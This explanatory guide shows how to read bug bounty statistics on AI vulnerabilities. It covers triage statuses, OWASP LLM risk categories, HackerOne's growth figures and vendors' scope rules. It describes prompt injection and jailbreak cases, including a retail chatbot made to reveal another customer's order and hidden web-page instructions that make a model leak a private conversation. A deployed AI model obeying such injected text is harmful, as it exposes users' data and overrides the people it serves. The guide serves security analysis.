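# How to Interpret Bug Bounty Statistics on AI Vulnerabilities

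## What bug bounty platforms count and what prevalence means

A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws in its products. Some organizations, such as Google, run their own bug bounties. Many others use a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts the rules, receives the reports and often checks them. An organization that welcomes reports but doesn't pay for them runs a vulnerability disclosure program. The word "program" covers both kinds.

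The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) has published an annual report since 2017, and recent editions give separate figures for flaws in AI products, many of them built on large language models (systems that produce text in reply to text). According to the 2025 edition, the number of accepted AI reports grew 210% in one year. People often quote such numbers as evidence of how common the flaws are, but whether the numbers support that conclusion depends on how a flaw in a product comes to be counted.

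### The life of one report

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a bug bounty on HackerOne. Its program page sets out the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. The scope includes the website's customer-service chatbot, which can look up orders. A researcher tests the chatbot in her spare time. She is a typical participant. In the survey behind HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 44% of respondents called themselves independent security researchers, and many fitted the work around a job. She finds that a certain message makes the chatbot show the name and address on somebody else's order, and she confirms this with a second account of her own.

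She then writes a submission, which is any report a program receives, whatever the outcome. It includes a title, steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration and a description of the possible harm. Bugcrowd's *Submission overview* lists much the same contents, plus the affected product and a priority from P1 (most severe) to P5.

Under the rules in HackerOne's *Report States*, her submission starts with the status New. The next step is triage, which determines whether the submission is valid, a duplicate, merely informative, out of scope or spam. The retailer buys triage from HackerOne, so a HackerOne analyst makes the first check. Triage staff at Intigriti work in a similar way. According to Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, they try to reproduce the flaw, confirm that it fits the scope, and then either forward the submission or close it.

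The analyst gets the same result as the researcher and sets the status to Pending Program Review. The retailer's own security team then reviews the report. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a page from the software company's public handbook, describes this second check at a real program. GitLab's staff review the platform's validation and decide whether the report is out of scope, a duplicate or a description of an intended feature. If it is none of these, they score its severity on CVSS, a standard scale, copy it into GitLab's own tracking system, and only then mark it Triaged.

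The retailer's team does the same and pays the researcher $1,000, close to the $1,090 average bounty that HackerOne reported for 2025 across all kinds of flaw. The retailer's engineers add a check so that the chatbot can retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders. The researcher tests again, the status changes to Resolved, and HackerOne adds seven points to her reputation score.

In summer, HackerOne totals the valid reports for the year to the end of June. Valid reports are submissions that a program or platform has accepted as real, in-scope vulnerabilities. HackerOne counted about 84,900 in the year to June 2025 and 92,194 the year after. Her report adds one to the total and to the subtotals for AI and prompt injection. It counts once whether the chatbot serves two hundred customers or twenty million, and it doesn't show whether rival retailers' chatbots have the same flaw.

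Small changes to the story would alter whether her report counts. If another researcher had reported the flaw a week earlier, her report would have closed as a duplicate and the earlier one would have counted. If the retailer had accepted the risk, her report would have closed as informative. If the analyst had been unable to reproduce the flaw, the analyst would have asked for more information, and the report would have closed as informative after 30 days without any. In the last two cases, the total of valid reports would be one lower even though the chatbot had the same flaw.

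Companies that run their own programs have their own sequences of steps for handling reports. At Google, "Accepted" means that an engineer has filed a bug with the product team. A panel votes afterwards and may still find that the report is out of scope, that it duplicates another, or that the product works as intended.

### Closing statuses on HackerOne and Bugcrowd

HackerOne has five closing statuses: Resolved, Informative, Duplicate, Not Applicable and Spam. Bugcrowd groups its statuses into open, accepted and rejected, and describes them for customers in *Assigning Submission Statuses* and for researchers in *Understanding substates*. The table compares the two platforms. The points in it are changes to a researcher's reputation on HackerOne.

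| What happened | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is real and awaits a fix | Triaged (still open) | Unresolved (accepted) |
| The organization has fixed the flaw | Resolved, +7 | Resolved (accepted) |
| The report is correct but the organization will not act on it | Informative, 0 | Informational (accepted in the customer guide, rejected in the researcher guide) |
| Somebody reported the flaw earlier, or the organization already knew of it | Duplicate, +2, 0 or −5 depending on how the original closed | Takes the status of the original |
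| The flaw lies outside the scope | Often Informative, 0 | Out of Scope (rejected) |
| Staff find no valid issue that they can reproduce in the product | Not Applicable, −5 | Not Reproducible or Not Applicable (rejected) |
| The report describes no real vulnerability, or is abuse or advertising | Spam, −10 | No separate status |

HackerOne has no status called "valid", so a reader has to work out which statuses a total of valid reports includes. The total must include reports awaiting a fix, since HackerOne also publishes the growth of "open valid reports". The word "triaged" is also ambiguous. On HackerOne, it means that staff have validated the flaw and passed it on for repair, although in rare cases they later reclassify the report as duplicate or informative. Bugcrowd tells customers that its engineer has confirmed a triaged submission as valid and unique, but tells researchers that such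 a submission may be valid and needs another review.

Bugcrowd's researcher guide lists Informational among the rejected statuses but also marks it as a valid submission. This affects a program's acceptance rate, which is valid reports divided by submissions over the same period. Suppose a program receives 100 submissions, accepts 20 as flaws that need a fix and closes 15 as Informational. Its acceptance rate is 20% if Informational reports count as rejected and 35% if they count as valid.

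### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and conventional flaws

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents all reach the model as one stream of text. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI testing, contrasts models with databases, where programmers can keep commands apart from data in a way that models don't allow.

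The furniture case is a direct prompt injection, because the attacker types the text into the chatbot. In an indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a user who asks a model to summarize a web page containing hidden instructions, which cause the private conversation to leak to an outsider. The user has done nothing wrong and may never notice the leak.

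A jailbreak is user input that makes a model produce output its developer has prohibited. A customer who gets the furniture chatbot to write insults has jailbroken it, but this doesn't put other customers' data at risk. HackerOne partly separates such cases by dividing AI reports into AI security reports, which cover flaws such as prompt injection or exposed endpoints, and AI safety reports, which cover harmful or unreliable output.

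Sources disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. An older edition of OWASP's *LLM01* treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, while the 2026 edition, according to Respan, treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them different techniques. OWASP's 2025 entry also includes accidental injection, such as when an applicant's language model follows an instruction that an employer placed in a job description to catch AI-written applications. A total for "prompt injection" can therefore rise or fall when the definition changes, even if the products stay the same.

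All of these are model-specific flaws, which exist because of how a model responds to input. AI products also have conventional flaws. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) points out that a web application containing a language model can still have SQL injection (a database runs an attacker's input as a command) or broken authentication. If the retailer's order page showed any order to anyone who typed its number, that would be a conventional flaw because it would exist even without the chatbot.

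The two kinds often occur together. In the furniture case, the model obeyed a message it should have ignored, and the lookup function didn't check whose order it was fetching. The engineers fixed the function and the report was closed as Resolved, though the model may well still obey the message. The report is counted under prompt injection, but another analyst could reasonably have filed it under access control.

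### The list that sorts the reports

HackerOne sorts its AI reports by the categories of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance and is best known for its ranked lists of risks. OWASP (2026) released the third edition of this list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) gives the ten categories in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (a model with more tools or permissions than its task needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from or retrieves), unbounded consumption (requests that run up costs or overload the service), misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks of the developer's instructions and similar material), vector and embedding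 weaknesses (flaws in the search that picks documents for a model to read), and improper output handling (software that acts on a model's output without checking it).

Prompt injection has come first in every edition of OWASP's top ten, but that rank mainly reflects a judgement about importance rather than frequency. Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, Respan reports, OWASP's team collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, classified the 6,639 with enough detail, and gave that record a quarter of the weight and the vote three quarters. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would fall outside the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right,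 but the count would also be low if clean cases were rare.

The meaning of a category number can also change between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. HackerOne's 2025 report used category names from the 2023 edition, such as "overreliance", while its 2026 figures include system prompt leakage, a category added in the 2025 edition. Bugcrowd classifies submissions by its own scheme, the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy. Anyone comparing categories across years or platforms needs to check the labels first.

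### Five quantities that headlines confuse

Prevalence is the share of a defined set of AI products that have a given flaw at a given time. An example is the share of retailers' public chatbots that would show a stranger's order to a user on a particular day. Not every percentage measures prevalence. Help Net Security reports that about one in three findings from the security firm Cobalt's penetration tests of AI systems are rated high risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems. In these tests, clients commission attacks on their own systems. The figures are shares of findings, so they don't measure how many of the systems had a flaw.

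Attack frequency is how often people try to exploit a flaw. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) offers a figure of this type: longer malicious payloads approached 1% of the prompts that the security vendor observed in May 2026. Flaws and attacks can diverge widely. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports a count by the firm VulnCheck of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI help in the first half of 2026, of which 14 had confirmed exploitation. (These are flaws found by means of AI, in software of every kind.)

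HackerOne itself has confused reports with attacks. In its press release, HackerOne (2025) stated that valid reports of prompt injection rose 540%. A heading in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* gave the same figure as "prompt injection attacks surged 540%". The figure measures growth in the reports that programs accepted from researchers, not growth in attacks.

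Testing effort is the time researchers spend looking for a kind of flaw. Data on hours is scarce, but surveys offer a rough substitute. The share of HackerOne's respondents who work on AI products, for example, rose from 9% to 19% in a year. The number of submissions depends on testing effort and on how easy reports are to write, and the number of valid reports also depends on triage. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague said that, across all kinds of flaws, submissions to bug bounty platforms had grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9 times.

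People confused reported counts with prevalence before there were AI products. In January 2015 a headline said that SQL injection flaws had surged to their highest level in three years. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, objected that the figure came from a public catalogue whose maintainers do not promise to cover every disclosure.

The number of valid reports can triple while prevalence stays the same. Suppose 300 of 1,000 retail chatbots have the furniture retailer's flaw, a prevalence of 30%. In the first year, researchers test 100 of the chatbots at random, find the flaw in 30 and send one report for each, and the programs accept all 30 reports. Over the next year, retailers fix some chatbots and launch others with the same flaw, so the number with the flaw stays at 300. Researchers have heard that programs pay for such findings, and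 they now test 300 chatbots. They find the flaw in 90, and the programs accept 90 reports.

Valid reports tripled from 30 to 90, a growth factor (the later value divided by the earlier one) of 3.0, or a rise of 200%. Prevalence was 30% in both years. The total could triple even if the products improved. If only 150 chatbots still had the flaw in the second year and researchers tested 600, they would again find 90. Somebody who sees only the totals cannot tell whether prevalence fell or stayed the same.

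Anyone who has to cite or act on a published figure can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. What did the publisher count (submissions, valid reports, programs or payments), and over what period?
2. Which AI products and which kinds of finding did the programs accept?
3. How did triage staff close duplicates and rejected submissions, and are any of those in the total?
4. What did the programs pay, and did researchers turn to AI products because of it?
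5. What did the programs do with findings that occur on some attempts and not on others?
6. Given those answers, what range of prevalence fits the figure, and what share of the flaws comes from the model?

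## Finding out what the published figures counted

HackerOne published growth figures for AI in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 annual reports. It changed the unit, the period and the categories between editions, so the figures do not form a single series, although they come from one company and have similar names. Synack (2026), a company that tests clients' systems with its own pool of outside researchers, has published another growth figure that readers could easily compare with HackerOne's.

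### The figures side by side

The table shows what each publisher counted, over what period and against what. The growth factor follows each percentage rise.

| Publisher and edition | What it counted | Result | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne 2024 | AI assets in scope | +171% (2.71) | June 2023 to August 2024 | No starting date given |
| HackerOne 2024 | AI safety issues | 55% | June 2023 to August 2024 | All AI vulnerabilities reported |
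| HackerOne 2025 | Valid AI reports | +210% (3.10) | July 2024 to June 2025 | Previous year |
| HackerOne 2025 | Valid reports of prompt injection | +540% (6.40) | July 2024 to June 2025 | Previous year |
| HackerOne 2025 | Valid reports of sensitive information disclosure | +152% (2.52) | July 2024 to June 2025 | Previous year |
| HackerOne 2025 | Programs with AI in scope or with a valid AI report | 1,121, +270% (3.70) | July 2024 to June 2025 | Previous year |
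| HackerOne 2025 | Valid reports of all kinds | 84,900, +7% (1.07) | July 2024 to June 2025 | Previous year |
| HackerOne 2026 | Valid AI reports | +222% (3.22) | July 2025 to June 2026 | Two years earlier |
| HackerOne 2026 | Valid reports of system prompt leakage | +557% (6.57) | July 2025 to June 2026 | Two years earlier |
| HackerOne 2026 | Valid reports of misinformation | +455% (5.55) | July 2025 to June 2026 | Two years earlier |
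| HackerOne 2026 | Valid reports of improper output handling | +264% (3.64) | July 2025 to June 2026 | Two years earlier |
| HackerOne's chief executive, to Help Net Security | Programs with AI assets in scope | Doubled (2.0) | 2026 edition | Two years earlier |
| HackerOne 2026 | Valid reports of all kinds | 92,194 | July 2025 to June 2026 | No comparison given |
| Synack 2026 | AI and LLM security missions | +120% (2.20) | 2025 | 2024 |

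Both 2024 figures come from a press release in which HackerOne wrote that AI assets in scope had risen 171%, "with 55% of all AI vulnerabilities reported being AI safety issues". An asset is a single item that a program lists for testing, such as a website, an app or a model. The 171% therefore measures growth in what organizations opened to testing, not the number of flaws found. The 55% is a share of flaws, but it is unclear from the word "reported" whether HackerOne counted every submission or only the valid ones. The 2024 data also cover 15 months, the last two of which fall inside the year that the 2025 edition covers.

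In the 2025 edition, the balance shifted from safety towards security. HackerOne wrote that "out of the 210% increase", 65% were AI security issues and 35% were AI safety issues. This could mean 65% of all valid AI reports in the year or 65% of the additional ones. If the base year had 100 valid AI reports, with 55 on safety and 45 on security as in the 2024 edition, the next year had 310. If the new split applies to all 310, security reports rose from 45 to about 202 and safety reports from 55 to about 109. If it applies only to the 210 additional reports, security reports rose to about 182 and safety reports to about 129. On either reading, security reports at least quadrupled, while safety reports roughly doubled. These figures are approximate because the 55% comes from a slightly different period, but they show that the 210% is an average of two quite different growth rates. SC Media's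 *HackerOne bug bounties increase* described the 210% as a rise of more than 200% in "AI security issues", although a third or more of the reports concerned harmful or unreliable output.

HackerOne published all of these AI growth rates without the number of reports behind them. A 540% rise could be from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) gives the closest thing to a report count, which is more than $2.1 million in bounties for AI flaws.

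Prompt injection reports grew by a factor of 6.40 and all AI reports by a factor of 3.10, so prompt injection's share of AI reports about doubled. That share must therefore have been 48% or less in the base year, provided that HackerOne files each report under only one category. The 540% rise in prompt injection reports was the largest in its chart. Reports of sensitive information disclosure rose 152%, and changes in the other eight OWASP categories ranged from a 5% fall to a 233% rise.

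### Whether the 2025 and 2026 editions form a series

The headline figure of 210% growth in valid AI reports covers one year, and the 222% published the following year covers two. Someone who saw only the headlines might conclude that AI reports more than tripled twice. If both figures start from the year to June 2024, the number of valid AI reports was 3.10 times the starting value after one year and 3.22 times after two. It therefore grew by about 4% in the second year (3.22 / 3.10 ≈ 1.04), or between 3.5% and 4.2% allowing for rounding in the published percentages.

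Valid reports of all kinds rose about 9% over the same twelve months, from 84,900 to 92,194, so AI reports would have grown more slowly than reports overall. That is possible, since programs may have fixed the easy cases or tightened what they accept, but three things in the published figures suggest that the counting method differed between the two editions.

The number of programs is the clearest example. In the 2025 edition it rose 3.7-fold in one year to 1,121, which implies about 303 in the base year. According to Help Net Security's interview with Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, the number of programs with AI assets in scope doubled in two years. Doubling 303 gives about 606. If both figures counted the same thing, nearly half of the 1,121 programs would have removed AI from their scope within a year, while HackerOne was describing steady expansion.

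The definitions probably account for most of the gap. In 2025 HackerOne counted programs that had AI in scope and also programs that did not but had received a valid AI report. For example, a retailer that lists only its website may still accept a report about the chatbot on that website. Sprague's figure covers only programs with AI in scope. If her two years start from the same base year, and if the number of programs with AI in scope did not fall in the second year, then at most about 606 programs had AI in scope in 2025, and the other 500 or so were counted only because they had received a valid AI report.

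One valid AI report was enough to add a program to the 2025 total. Part of the 270% rise in programs is therefore the same growth as the 210% rise in reports, so the two figures are not independent evidence that the market was growing.

Prompt injection led the 2025 figures with a 540% rise in reports, but HackerOne's page for the 2026 edition gives no growth rate for it. The page lists two-year rises of 557% for system prompt leakage, 455% for misinformation and 264% for improper output handling. If prompt injection reports had stayed level in the second year, their two-year growth would still have been 540%, the second highest. If the three listed categories are the fastest-growing, prompt injection must have grown by less than 264% over the two years, which means reports fell by at least 43% in the second year. But HackerOne does not call them the fastest-growing, so it may have left out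 categories that grew faster. Or its staff may have moved reports from prompt injection into newer categories, so that the count fell even though researchers were not finding fewer such flaws.

HackerOne may also have revised its count for the base year. When it adopted newer categories, it may have gone back through older reports and recognized more of them as AI reports. Suppose the 2025 edition counted 100 AI reports in the base year and 310 in the next. If HackerOne later raised the base to 150 but left the 310 unchanged, the 2026 total would be 3.22 times 150, or 483, and growth in the second year would be 56%. If it raised both years by half, growth would still be 4%. Without the counts, a reader cannot tell these cases apart.

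HackerOne also gave two-year figures in this edition for its backlog of open reports (up 131%) and for the time that organizations take to fix critical flaws (down 61%). This makes it less likely that it preferred a two-year comparison here because a 4% rise would make a poor headline. However, it used one-year growth for reports about source code, which tripled. In the notes on the 2026 page, HackerOne cautions that its survey of security leaders is not directly comparable with earlier ones, but the notes contain no similar caution about how staff classified AI reports.

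It is safest to cite each figure only as its own edition reports it. HackerOne counted 3.22 times as many valid AI reports in the year to June 2026 as two years before. The 4% figure should be cited only with the condition "if the editions are comparable". The two-year factor also gives average annual growth of 79%, but that is no better to cite, because it describes neither year if the 2025 figure is right.

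The scope figures for 2024 and 2025 can't be chained, because the 171% rise in 2024 is in assets and the 270% rise in 2025 is in programs. Multiplying them gives a factor of ten that does not measure anything.

### Categories that changed between editions

The two editions follow different OWASP lists, but two of the three categories in the 2026 headline are closely related to categories in the older list. "Insecure output handling" became "improper output handling", and "misinformation" replaced "overreliance".

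The figures for that second pair are hard to reconcile. No category except prompt injection grew by more than 233% in the 2025 edition, so overreliance reports grew by a factor of 3.33 at most. Misinformation reports grew by a factor of 5.55 over two years. If the two labels cover the same reports, the category grew by at least 67% in the second year, while AI reports as a whole grew by 4%. Other categories would have had to shrink. It seems at least as likely that "misinformation" includes reports that staff would not have filed under "overreliance".

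System prompt leakage, the release of a developer's hidden instructions, became a separate OWASP category only after the base year had ended. To report a 557% rise since the base year, HackerOne must have had a base-year count, either because staff re-sorted the old reports or because HackerOne already used a similar label of its own. It has not explained which. If it relied on an earlier label, a change in filing alone could produce a rise that large. For example, if researchers reported 100 such leaks in each of the two years, staff might have filed 15 of the base-year reports under a label for leaked prompts and the other 85 under sensitive information disclosure, the natural place for them then. If staff filed all 100 under the new category in the later year, the published growth would be 567%.

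HackerOne has described this kind of relabelling in its own data on conventional flaws. In the 2025 edition, valid reports of "improper authorization" (software that fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something) fell 9% to 1,168. HackerOne attributed the fall to "a more precise classification of these vulnerabilities by researchers and triage teams". Reports rose in two neighbouring categories, by 18% to 8,787 for improper access control and by 29% to 6,016 for insecure direct object reference, where changing a number in a request brings up someone else's record.

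HackerOne published the counts, so readers can check whether relabelling explains the changes. The counts and percentage changes imply that improper authorization lost about 115 reports, while the other two categories together gained about 2,700. Relabelling can account for the whole fall but very little of the rise. The three categories combined grew about 19%, and that figure does not depend on how staff divided reports among them.

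Adding related categories together like this is the best available way to handle a change of labels. It doesn't work for the AI categories, because growth rates cannot be combined without the underlying counts. To tell whether reports of leaked prompts, prompt injection and information disclosure rose as a group, a reader would need the number of reports in each category for each year, and HackerOne has not published any of those numbers.

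### How 1,121 programs became 1,121 new assets

Wording can change a figure's meaning even when the number stays the same, and the count of programs went through several versions within weeks.

On one page, HackerOne's 2025 report defines the 1,121 as programs "with AI in scope or with a valid AI report". Another page repeats that definition but labels the 270% beside it as the yearly increase "of AI in program scope". HackerOne's press release then stated that 1,121 programs "included AI in scope", though the report's definition also covers programs that had only received a valid AI report. The heading for that item was "AI in production is expanding exponentially". The count doesn't measure AI in production, because a company can run a chatbot for years before inviting researchers to attack it. Two yearly values also can't show that growth is exponential, since a straight line fits any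 two points equally well.

The release also described the 270% as growth in "AI program adoption", and BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* (2025) repeated the phrase. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) gives the full definition of the 1,121 programs but calls the 270% a rise in "AI adoption", which a reader could take to mean that nearly four times as many companies now use AI. Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, a post on HackerOne's site, keeps both halves of the definition but gives the count as "more than 1,121".

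Knowles departed furthest from the original, reporting that customers had brought in "1,121 new AI assets", up 73% on the previous year. The original figure was the total number of programs, not the number of new assets. The 73% appears nowhere in HackerOne's report, but it may come from a miscalculation. If the total rose from about 303 to 1,121, the increase was about 818, which is 73% of 1,121. Whoever produced the figure seems to have divided the increase by the later total, but a growth rate uses the earlier one.

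Sprague's statement in the press release may contain a related slip. She said that enterprises had expanded AI security initiatives "at nearly three times last year's pace", but a 270% rise is a factor of 3.7, or nearly four times. "Nearly three times" would fit a factor of 2.7. "Pace" also properly refers to a comparison of two growth rates, which HackerOne did not publish.

Figures from different surveys have been combined in the same way. HackerOne reported that 78% of its customers said in 2025 that their concern about AI risks had grown, and then that 48% had ranked generative AI among their top security risks a year earlier. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, with the 78% coming from 99 customers and the 2024 report drawing on a panel of 500 security leaders. Bozdemir (2025) nevertheless presented the figures as a trend in *AI Security Findings Are Growing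 Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, writing on HackerOne's site that 78% said their concern had grown, "up from 48% just a year earlier".

### What the 540% turned into

The 540% rise for prompt injection has circulated under several descriptions besides the correct one, and each would need different evidence to support it.

| Wording of the 540% rise | Who used it | What would support the wording |
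|---|---|---|
| Valid reports of prompt injection | HackerOne, in the list of findings in its press release | A count of accepted reports, which HackerOne has |
| Prompt injection vulnerabilities or flaws | HackerOne, in the opening of the same release; BetaNews; SC Media | A count of flaws in products, whether or not anyone has found them |
| Prompt injection attacks | Knowles; HackerOne, in a blog heading | Records of attempts by real attackers |
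| The fastest-growing threat in AI security | HackerOne; BetaNews | Attempts and resulting harm, for every kind of threat to AI |

"Vulnerabilities" is the easiest of these to excuse, since a valid report does concern a vulnerability. But "a 540% surge in vulnerabilities" sounds like a statement about products. A flaw that had been in a chatbot for three years counts toward the surge if a researcher reported it in 2025.

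Knowles used two of the wordings in one article. She wrote near the top that prompt injection attacks had risen 540%, and lower down that valid prompt injection reports had. Anyone who quotes the opening paragraph will repeat the wrong one. HackerOne's landing page for the report, *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025), calls prompt injection "the fastest-growing attack vector" (a route that attackers use). HackerOne's data support only the narrower claim that, among the ten OWASP categories, valid reports of prompt injection grew fastest on one platform between two particular years.

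Programs on HackerOne accepted 6.4 times as many prompt injection reports in the year to June 2025 as in the year before.

### Reports about AI and reports written by AI

An "AI report" can mean a report about a flaw in an AI system or a report written by AI, since researchers now use language models to find flaws and write up their findings. HackerOne's 210% increase refers to reports about flaws in AI systems, regardless of who or what wrote them.

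Space Security Sentinel's *HackerOne Exec Explains Key Security Trends in the Age of AI* (2026) comes close to merging reports about AI with reports generated by AI. It paraphrases Laurie Mercer, a security architect at HackerOne, as seeing many more reports "either related to or generated by AI tools", and gives the 210% figure in the next sentence, so a hurried reader would apply it to both kinds. The article does not equate them, and Mercer later separates reports that affect AI systems, reports people made with AI help, and AI agents that search for flaws at scale. In a webinar that HackerOne summarized, the company's director of triage, Jewel Timpe, also distinguished reports on AI assets from AI-generated reports.

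HackerOne separately counted the reports from hackbots, programs that look for flaws on their own, and credited them with more than 560 valid reports. Williams says they submitted over 1,100, of which nearly half were valid. The valid hackbot reports made up less than 1% of the 84,900 valid reports that year, and most did not concern AI products. By Williams's figures, 78% of them were cross-site scripting, a conventional flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser.

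Reports by people who used AI as an aid are much harder to count. Sprague told Help Net Security that she could not reliably say how many AI-generated submissions were useful and how many were worthless, because it is hard to tell whether a person, a model or both produced a report. Some of the growth in reports about AI flaws may therefore come from people using AI tools to find those flaws. The 210% figure includes such reports but does not count them separately, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

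### What Synack and Bugcrowd measure

Synack's 120% figure measures growth in AI missions, which are pieces of testing work that Synack offers to its researchers. Clients therefore ordered more than twice as much AI testing in 2025 as in 2024. The figure is one of the few published measures of testing effort, which HackerOne's counts leave out, but it does not measure what the testers found. Synack reported more than 11,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across its customers in 2025, a total it described as relatively stable year over year, and gave no separate total for AI systems.

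The release also puts injection vulnerabilities at 40.6% of Synack's findings. In security, "injection" has long meant a family of conventional flaws that includes SQL injection. The release does not mention prompt injection, so the 40.6% can't be read as a figure for it.

Bugcrowd's 2026 report on hackers is a survey, so its percentages are shares of the people who answered. They describe what researchers say they do and cannot be compared with a count of reports.

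### What the publishers sell

HackerOne makes money by hosting programs, checking reports and testing customers' systems. The page for its 2026 edition pairs findings with products. The 222% rise in AI reports appears with the question "How much of yours has actually been tested like an attacker would?" and a link to HackerOne's AI red teaming, a service in which experts attack a customer's AI system on request. The finding that security teams learn of flaws faster than they can fix them appears with a link to a product for fixing flaws. In 2024, HackerOne used the subtitle of its press release to report that 67% of respondents thought an external, unbiased review was the best way to uncover problems in generative AI, which HackerOne also sells. Bozdemir opens with the 210% and then recommends continuous outside testing and AI-assisted triage.

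HackerOne's interest could affect which categories it names, which years it compares, and whether it prints a growth rate or the count behind it, though none of this suggests that it miscounted. Its interest could also affect how it interprets the numbers, and "threat" and "attack vector" are both HackerOne's words.

Synack has a similar interest, since its release promotes an AI-powered testing product called Sara. Its total number of vulnerabilities had hardly changed, so its chief marketing officer, Angela Heindl-Schober, argued that "stable vulnerability volume is not a sign that risk is stable". She attributed the risk to a widening gap between the systems that organizations run and those that they test. She may be right about the gap, but HackerOne recommends more testing because its count rose, and Synack recommends it even though its count didn't, so neither company's advice depends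 on the count.

Anyone who has to rely on one of these figures can ask the publisher for what it left out. From HackerOne, they would need the number of valid AI reports in each of the three years to June 2026, all sorted under the same edition of OWASP's list, and separate counts of programs that had AI in scope and programs that had only received a report. Those numbers would show whether growth in the second year was 4% or much higher, and whether prompt injection reports fell or only moved to another category.

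## Checking which AI findings a program accepts

A program's scope determines in advance which findings it will accept, so readers need to know the scope even when report counts are complete. If a vendor excludes jailbreaks, researchers can find hundreds of them and none will appear among its valid reports. Scope differs between vendors and has changed often, so a reader has to compare a published total with the rules that applied in the same months.

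### Rules at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI runs two public bug bounties. The one for security vulnerabilities excludes problems with the models themselves. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a comparison of 264 vendors, quotes OpenAI's explanation that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

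The other is a safety bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened on 25 March 2026 for AI-specific harm that doesn't qualify as a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes over a victim's agent (an AI product that acts for its user, such as ChatGPT Agent) and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), for example, invited researchers looked for one prompt that would make the model answer ten prohibited questions about biology and chemistry.

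Anthropic's public bug bounty on HackerOne covers its "infrastructure and code". The policy dated 7 May 2026 excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks researchers to email those. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid vulnerability disclosure program and sent researchers to the paid one. The older policy had excluded adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Neither policy mentions prompt injection. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, also on HackerOne, accepts universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get prohibited output from a model whatever the request.

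Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI products on 26 October 2023. AI reports at first went to the Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), Google's bug bounty for product features that people can misuse. In October 2025 Google moved them to a dedicated AI program with eight categories. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the most serious category as attacks that change a victim's account or data in a way that clearly harms security. SecurityWeek lists separate rewards for theft of sensitive data, and reports that Google excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections that affect only content.

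Microsoft sorts AI flaws mainly by their effect, using a severity classification it announced in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating is Important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls the finding a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

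Meta's rules are harder to compare with these. Piao and colleagues place Meta among the nine vendors that support AI reports most actively. They quote Meta as excluding findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced" and as paying less for flaws that give only "limited internal access". The table covers the other four vendors and gives the date of each policy.

| Kind of finding | Accepted by | Excluded or handled separately by |
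|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Anthropic, model safety program, universal jailbreaks only (undated page); OpenAI, private GPT-5 campaign, universal jailbreaks (August to September 2025) | OpenAI, safety bounty (March 2026); Anthropic, public bounty (May 2026); Google, AI program (October 2025) |
| Harmful or false output | OpenAI, safety bounty, case by case, if there is a direct path to harm and a specific fix (March 2026) | OpenAI, security bounty (September 2025); Anthropic, public bounty (May 2026); Google, AI program (October 2025); Microsoft (November 2024) |
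| System prompt disclosure | Possibly OpenAI, safety bounty, as proprietary information (March 2026) | Microsoft (November 2024) |
| Direct prompt injection | Microsoft, if it reaches another user's data or privileges (November 2024) | Google, AI program, if it affects only content (October 2025); Microsoft, if it only changes the output (November 2024) |
| Indirect prompt injection with data theft or unwanted actions | OpenAI, safety bounty (March 2026); Google, AI program, under data theft or account changes (October 2025); Microsoft (November 2024) | Anthropic, public bounty, if staff treat it as a model response (May 2026) |
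| Conventional flaw | OpenAI, security bounty (March 2026); Anthropic, public bounty (May 2026); Microsoft, under its older definitions (November 2024) | OpenAI, safety bounty, which passes it to the security bounty (March 2026) |

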